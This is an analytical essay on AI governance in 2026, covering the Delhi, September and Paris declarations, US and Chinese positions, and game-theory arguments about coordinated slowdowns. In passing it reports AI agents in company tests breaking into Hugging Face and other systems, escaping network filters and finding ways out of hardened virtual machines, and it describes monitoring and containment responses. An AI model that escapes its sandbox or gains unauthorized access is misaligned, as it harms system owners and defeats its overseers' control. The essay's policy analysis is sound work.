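The declaration is dated 18–19 February, the two days planned for the leaders' part of the summit, but India did not release it until Saturday 21 February. The day before, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was a "huge consensus" and that he was trying to maximise the number of signatories. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported at the time that the United States apparently would not sign.

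The United States did sign the summit declaration. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Totals vary because more signatories joined after the first announcement. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* later gave 91. The signatories included China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and a declaration acceptable to all of them was unlikely to contain demanding commitments.

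The declaration covers safety in two short paragraphs under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration never uses the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", and it does not mention misuse or loss of control. If "security" means protecting an AI system from attackers, it is narrower than safety, because a system can be secure against outsiders and still do something its operators never wanted.

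The declaration is not binding, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The signatories mostly "recognize" or "take note of" projects. They set no deadlines, create no body to follow up, and promise to respect national sovereignty. The rest of the declaration covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy use, much as the ministers' speeches did.

A separate set of commitments invited organisations and governments to work together. One, described in the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed*, concerns datasets and benchmarks for testing AI in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Participants keep "flexibility" over their tools and methods. The main aim is to make AI work better for more people, but such tests could also help with safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English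 might answer it in a language its developer never tested.

### Bletchley, Paris and Delhi

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | About 60 countries and organisations | 87 countries and two organisations on the embassy's list |
| United States | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |
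| United Kingdom | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Safety | Warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Asked for safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI | Recognised the importance of security and trust |
| Legal obligations | None | None | None |

The Bletchley Declaration was the most specific about danger. It named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, which are close to the two threats Hassabis described in Delhi. Its signatories also agreed to support shared scientific research on those dangers, and that agreement led to the International AI Safety Report. The Delhi declaration has more than three times as many national signatories, but it does not name those dangers or include a commitment to shared research on them.

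Britain's choices are harder to explain than America's. It refused to sign in Paris partly because it thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. The Delhi declaration is no stronger on either subject. Britain may have lowered its expectations of summit declarations, or it may not have wanted to disappoint India.

### How the United States could sign

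Brookings finds the American signature noteworthy because the Trump administration did not sign the Paris statement and has withdrawn from several international organisations. But signing in Delhi did not formally contradict the US refusal of "global governance". Kratsios used that term to mean bureaucracies and centralised control, and the declaration has neither. Its emphasis on voluntary, industry-led measures fits his policy, and its call for wider access to AI could help American companies find customers.

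Governments also had time to check the text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that went to European delegations on 10 February. American negotiators had probably seen a version too. If so, they knew that signing had no downside for them, while refusing might have offended the host.

The signature is still awkward for Kratsios. He had told other countries that looking after their people did not mean joining "purely symbolic" efforts, and this declaration is almost entirely symbolic. He had also criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is also non-binding, for its "general atmosphere of fear". The United States therefore seems to have judged these arrangements more by their subject than by how much control they involved, since it accepted a voluntary text about opportunity but refused to support a voluntary report about risk.

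### The September call for control

On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a much more demanding text. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) followed the summer's break-ins and referred to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. A day later, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

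The signatories asked for three things:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

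An institution that verified compliance would have inspection powers, which goes further than what Hassabis called for in Delhi. But the signatories asked only to explore the idea, and did not propose letting the institution block a release. The first request, for companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" tests, is also unclear because it doesn't specify who would make the tests mandatory or what should happen to a model that failed.

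The missing signatories limit the call more than its wording does. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. A refusal to sign doesn't prove that a government disagrees, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* points out in the case of France. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency. King Charles also met AI leaders in September, but as a constitutional monarch he can draw attention to a subject without being able to commit a government to anything.

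### The second refusal

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump responded to the calls for control by flatly rejecting any "globalist scheme" for governing the technology, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." In the newspaper's paraphrase, he added that his government would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead "safely and responsibly".

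Trump compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Hassabis had used the same comparison in 2023 to argue for regulation.

France called a Security Council meeting for the next day. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

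Other permanent members disagreed with him to different degrees. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global system of governance. Britain's foreign secretary said people could enjoy AI's full benefits only once it was regulated. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more solidarity and cooperation. The Russian representative thought each state should choose its own controls, a view close to the American one, but he wanted governments to continue an inclusive dialogue.

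Sam Altman of OpenAI was closer to France's position than to his own government's. He asked for common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and for fast, accurate systems for reporting incidents. This means not all American companies shared Washington's objection to common rules, although a company may prefer one international standard simply because it is cheaper to meet than many national ones.

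### The United States and China

Despite its refusal, the United States reached a separate arrangement with China in September, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents." Axios reported that the two countries agreed, after a summit that month, to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents.

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation through such a channel could prevent retaliation. But a channel helps only if the country responsible knows what its agents are doing and admits it. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days before anyone stopped them.

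Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The promise would be important if both governments put it in writing, but one side's spoken summary is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

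### The Paris Call

France gathered another group on 9 November, this time including companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

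The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse and to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", the two threats Hassabis had warned about. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare different companies' tests.

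The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and build ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The Paris Call goes further here than Hassabis's July proposal, which left out models that companies use only internally. The companies also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", editing an open-weight model to remove its tendency to refuse requests, but did not say how they would prevent it.

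Governments promised confidential channels for employees who report serious risks. On incident reports, the signatories saw value in improving existing arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is weaker than the September call, in which leaders asked outright for shared reporting.

Other wording leaves the companies considerable freedom. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and none of the promises has a deadline. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The complaint is fair, because the call itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore their promises. The companies do promise to comply with national authorities' standards, but that adds little in a country with few standards.

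The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google's absence is relevant because Hassabis had asked in Delhi for minimum standards covering both countries and companies. He no longer ran Google DeepMind by then, so the decision may not have been his. Google may also have preferred to focus on the standards body it was planning with OpenAI and Anthropic, though both of those companies took part in both projects.

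### A framework within a year

In September, António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported. His second term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

The table puts his call beside the other steps since February.

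| Step in 2026 | How far it goes | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi declaration, February | Dialogue and voluntary sharing of tools | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call for control, 21 September | Requests mandatory tests and an institution able to verify compliance | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US–China arrangement, September | Dialogue and a channel for incidents | Took part | Took part | Not involved |
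| Paris Call, 9 November | Promises common evaluations and ways to shut down models, without penalties | Absent | Absent | Signed by 10 November |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | Requests a global framework with independent oversight within a year | No agreement to sign | No agreement to sign | No agreement to sign |

A year is very short for a binding treaty, but probably long enough for countries to agree on how to define and report an AI incident. Bengio and Altman both asked the Security Council for something like this, and the Paris signatories have already promised to look into it. Independent oversight would be much harder to agree on, since governments would have to let outsiders examine companies they regard as strategic assets.

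### Whether the American position changed

The United States did not change its position on global governance of AI. Kratsios rejected it in February and warned against it again in September, the day after Trump had attacked the "globalist scheme". The United States also stayed out of both agreements that asked for outside evaluation of frontier models. It signed the Delhi declaration after declining to sign the one in Paris, but the Delhi text required nothing of its signatories.

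The administration's approach to risk changed more meaningfully. In February, Kratsios treated the emphasis on safety as an obstacle to adoption. By the autumn, the administration had agreed with its main rival on a way to discuss AI incidents, and Trump was talking about joint guardrails. It had also begun arranging tests of advanced models at home. The summer's break-ins probably contributed more to this change than any argument made in Delhi.

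The arrangement with China is still compatible with what Kratsios said, because the two governments deal with each other directly, no international body supervises them, and either can stop. Under the broad definition of global governance, which includes regular talks, the United States was taking part in it by September while still saying it rejected global governance. US policy would change in substance only if the United States accepted a rule or an inspection that it could not end at will, and the published accounts of the Shenzhen talks mention neither.

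## Whether one company can slow AI development

The BBC asked Hassabis in Delhi whether he had the power to slow AI progress and give experts more time to work on its challenges. He replied that Google DeepMind had a significant part in this but was "only one player in the ecosystem", according to the text on MyJoyOnline. He did not explain further, but his answer suggests a common argument against acting alone. In that argument, a careful company that slows down loses its customers, investors and engineers to rivals, which soon build the same systems with less care. The company therefore loses its influence without making anyone safer.

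The conclusion is too strong. The leading company can delay the most advanced systems by up to the length of its lead, though a company in second place can't delay them at all. Suppose the leader could finish a dangerous new model in January and its nearest rival could match it in May. If the leader waits until March, everyone else has two more months to prepare. If it waits until September, they get only four more months, because the rival finishes in May.

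Any company can also reduce the danger from its own work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's tests, and stopping those tests would have prevented the attack whatever Google or Anthropic did.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to race or slow down for safety work. The numbers are invented and measure how much each company values each outcome, counting profit, influence and safety together. Alder's number comes first.

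| What they do | Prisoners' dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Alder races, Birch slows down | 8, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Alder slows down, Birch races | 1, 8 | 1, 5 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, which Hassabis mentioned at Stanford, two companies, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to race or slow down. Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does. If Birch slows down, Alder gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both slowed down.

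The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Here a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 8, perhaps because its managers worry more about an accident or expect to pay for one. Each company now prefers to slow down if the other does. But if Alder expects Birch to race, Alder will race too, because it gets 3 by racing and only 1 by slowing down.

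Alder's choice in the stag hunt depends on how far it trusts Birch. If it thinks Birch is 50% likely to slow down, slowing is worth 3.5 on average and racing is worth 4. Slowing is the better choice only when that probability is above two-thirds. Verification can solve this problem, because if inspectors can show Alder that Birch has slowed down, Alder will do the same without anyone forcing it.

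Verification alone does not help in the prisoners' dilemma, because Alder still gets 8 points by racing even if it is certain that Birch has slowed down. Racing gets Alder 2 points more than slowing down whatever Birch does, so there must also be a penalty for cheating. The penalty must be worth more than 2 points if inspectors catch every company that cheats, and more than 4 if they catch only half.

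The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow down. Suppose Alder has four rivals, each 90% likely to slow down, and one company that keeps racing is enough to spoil the result for the rest. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four slow down is about 66%, just below the level at which Alder should slow down too.

### What Hassabis has said about racing and pausing

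Hassabis has long warned about competition in AI. In Paris in February 2025, he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He wanted international rules because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". On this view, a deal among companies isn't enough, because their governments are also racing.

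Hassabis had gone further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In another session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. He said "I think so", but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

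Transformer described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's answer also fits a stag hunt, since in both games the companies do better if they all slow down than if they all race. Chang would have had to ask Hassabis what he would do if every rival had already paused and nobody could check on Google DeepMind to find out which game he thought he was in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also preferred a slower pace, said "an enforceable agreement" was very hard to get. His worry about enforcement suggests he expected some companies to cheat.

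*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who thought Hassabis's promise was "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expects every competitor to agree soon. Wright is right that Hassabis gave up nothing by making it, but the promise still had some value, because in a stag hunt a company needs reasons to believe that its rivals would slow down too. A commitment to pause for a stated period if named rivals did the same, with outsiders checking, would have been a much better reason.

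### China's distance from the frontier

In the BBC interview, Hassabis said the United States and the West were only "slightly" ahead of China, which could catch up in "a matter of months". If so, even a slowdown by every Western company could delay the most advanced systems by months at most, unless Chinese companies joined. This is a strong argument against a long pause by the West alone. A two-week pause would use up only a small part of a lead of several months, so the argument against it is weak.

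President Trump gave a very different estimate in September, when he told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down safely, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion and said he would not "stifle growth". Neither man explained how he measured the lead. Its size could depend a good deal on whether one compares, say, the quality of companies' best models or the number of businesses using their products.

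### OpenAI's two pauses

In August and September 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work for safety reasons, without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. The August pause was the company's first such pause, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that.

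The September pause followed a smaller failure on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed this training after blocking its internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

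OpenAI used some of this time well. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are isolated simulated computers. Finding such holes before the next large training run improves safety, and OpenAI did not need Google's or Anthropic's cooperation to do it.

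The money and time lost are harder to judge. In August OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total for either. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the models being monitored. This expense could matter more than the pauses, because it continues after training resumes, and a careless rival can avoid it.

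Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models' break-ins. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, and that neither wanted to slow down enough to lose customers to a competitor. Even so, the two close rivals paused some of their training within a few weeks of each other, without a treaty or penalties, which is hard to explain if racing is always the better choice.

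But the pauses were also in the companies' own interest. Each company had just discovered that it could not reliably contain its agents, and it could have lost customers and investors after another break-in. Pausing to fix this problem did not commit either company to slower development. Neither stopped selling AI, and ABC News reported on 23 September that both had released new models within the past week. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop training for weeks and remain competitive, but they are much weaker evidence about a pause of six months or a year.

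### Altman at the Security Council

Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would "do so in the future". He denied that the company was "locked in a race" that left it no choice. Hassabis, by contrast, had written in July that "we are locked in" an intense race between companies and countries.

The two statements are less opposed than they sound, because Altman did not claim that slowing down alone would be enough. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. At the same meeting, Amodei similarly promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" but said that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company".

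Altman also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that standard would stop all frontier training, since nobody can prove the risk is zero. His more practical rule was that a company should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. But unless an outsider judges the case, a company under pressure from its rivals can decide that its own case is strong enough.

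Slowing down can also benefit a company commercially to some extent. Altman had said earlier that month that the shift towards safety would have a downside, but that maintaining confidence in American AI companies justified it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). If customers and governments reward care, companies gain less by racing alone, and their situation becomes more like a stag hunt.

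By the end of November OpenAI was stressing the drawbacks of acting alone more. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and wrote that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's experience therefore gives some support to both Hassabis's caution and Altman's confidence.

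### Whether leading companies create the race

Critics can object that Hassabis described the race as something that happened to his company, although his company was helping to drive it. On 11 February, nine days before the BBC published his interview, Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) credited him with making OpenAI declare a "code red". He told the magazine, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." Every company in a race can cite its competitors as the reason for its speed, and a leading company gives the others one of their best reasons to move fast.

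The best reply is that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies would keep building more capable models without Google, and Google would lose the technical knowledge and influence it can use to argue for safety rules. Hassabis also did not control Google's commercial strategy when he spoke in Delhi. He ran its AI laboratory, and he probably could not have halted work on Gemini for long without his superiors' agreement.

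This is a good reason for Google not to leave the race, but it doesn't excuse the company from smaller steps. Google could pause a risky training run, as its two main American rivals did, or promise to match a rival's safeguards. Altman made such a promise in September, when he said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). "Only one player" also understates Google's influence, because only a handful of companies are at the frontier and the others would certainly notice if one slowed down.

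In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including many of Hassabis's own staff, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it too. The letter asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call. His opposition matters because one well-funded company that keeps racing can make the others unwilling to stop.

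### A slowdown coordinated by a standards body

In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that the testing body he wanted the United States to create could become stricter if the danger grew, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Some reports made this sound more definite. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described a referee "with the power to hit pause", and Semafor wrote of a potential "mandated pause". Hassabis wrote only of coordination, and he did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence it would take, or whether the companies could refuse.

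Coordination could be enough in a stag hunt, where companies mainly need to know what their rivals are doing. But the body Hassabis proposed would examine finished models shortly before release, whereas a slowdown in development applies to training, which happens months earlier inside a company's data centres. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need records of large training runs and the computation they use. Otherwise a company could delay its releases, keep training in secret and come out of the slowdown further ahead.

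If the companies are in a prisoners' dilemma, the body would also need a way to penalize those that break a slowdown. Under the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, it could keep a model that failed its tests out of the American market. This would deter companies that want to sell a model immediately, but not a company that kept training during the slowdown and submitted the model for testing afterwards. To deter that company, the body would need the power to fine it or to reject models trained in breach of the slowdown.

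Competition law is a further obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Altman told his staff in August that OpenAI might slow down and seek to coordinate with other laboratories, but Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that any industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges. Constantin reported in September that Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver. A federally supervised body would have a better chance of getting one than a private club. The waiver would have to be narrow and temporary, because companies could also use a "safety" agreement to avoid competing.

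The companies would also have to agree on when to slow down. In September, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to seeking shared international standards on when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

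Measuring perplexity takes little computing power, but companies can compare their scores only if they use the same text and the same units. The score could also miss some of the most dangerous progress, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use the score alongside other tests, which is sensible, but it has not yet set the first limit or said what evidence would be enough to justify exceeding it.

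Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A standards body could most easily provide this for short pauses with a definite purpose. For example, the companies could agree that if one laboratory's agents escape onto the internet, all will stop similar training until they have checked for the same fault. Each would know what the others had to do and when the pause would end.

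A long slowdown would be much harder to sustain. Chips and data centres would keep improving, so more groups would be able to train a dangerous model, either in breach of the slowdown or after it ended. If China did not take part, its companies could also use the time to catch up, which Hassabis estimates would take only months.
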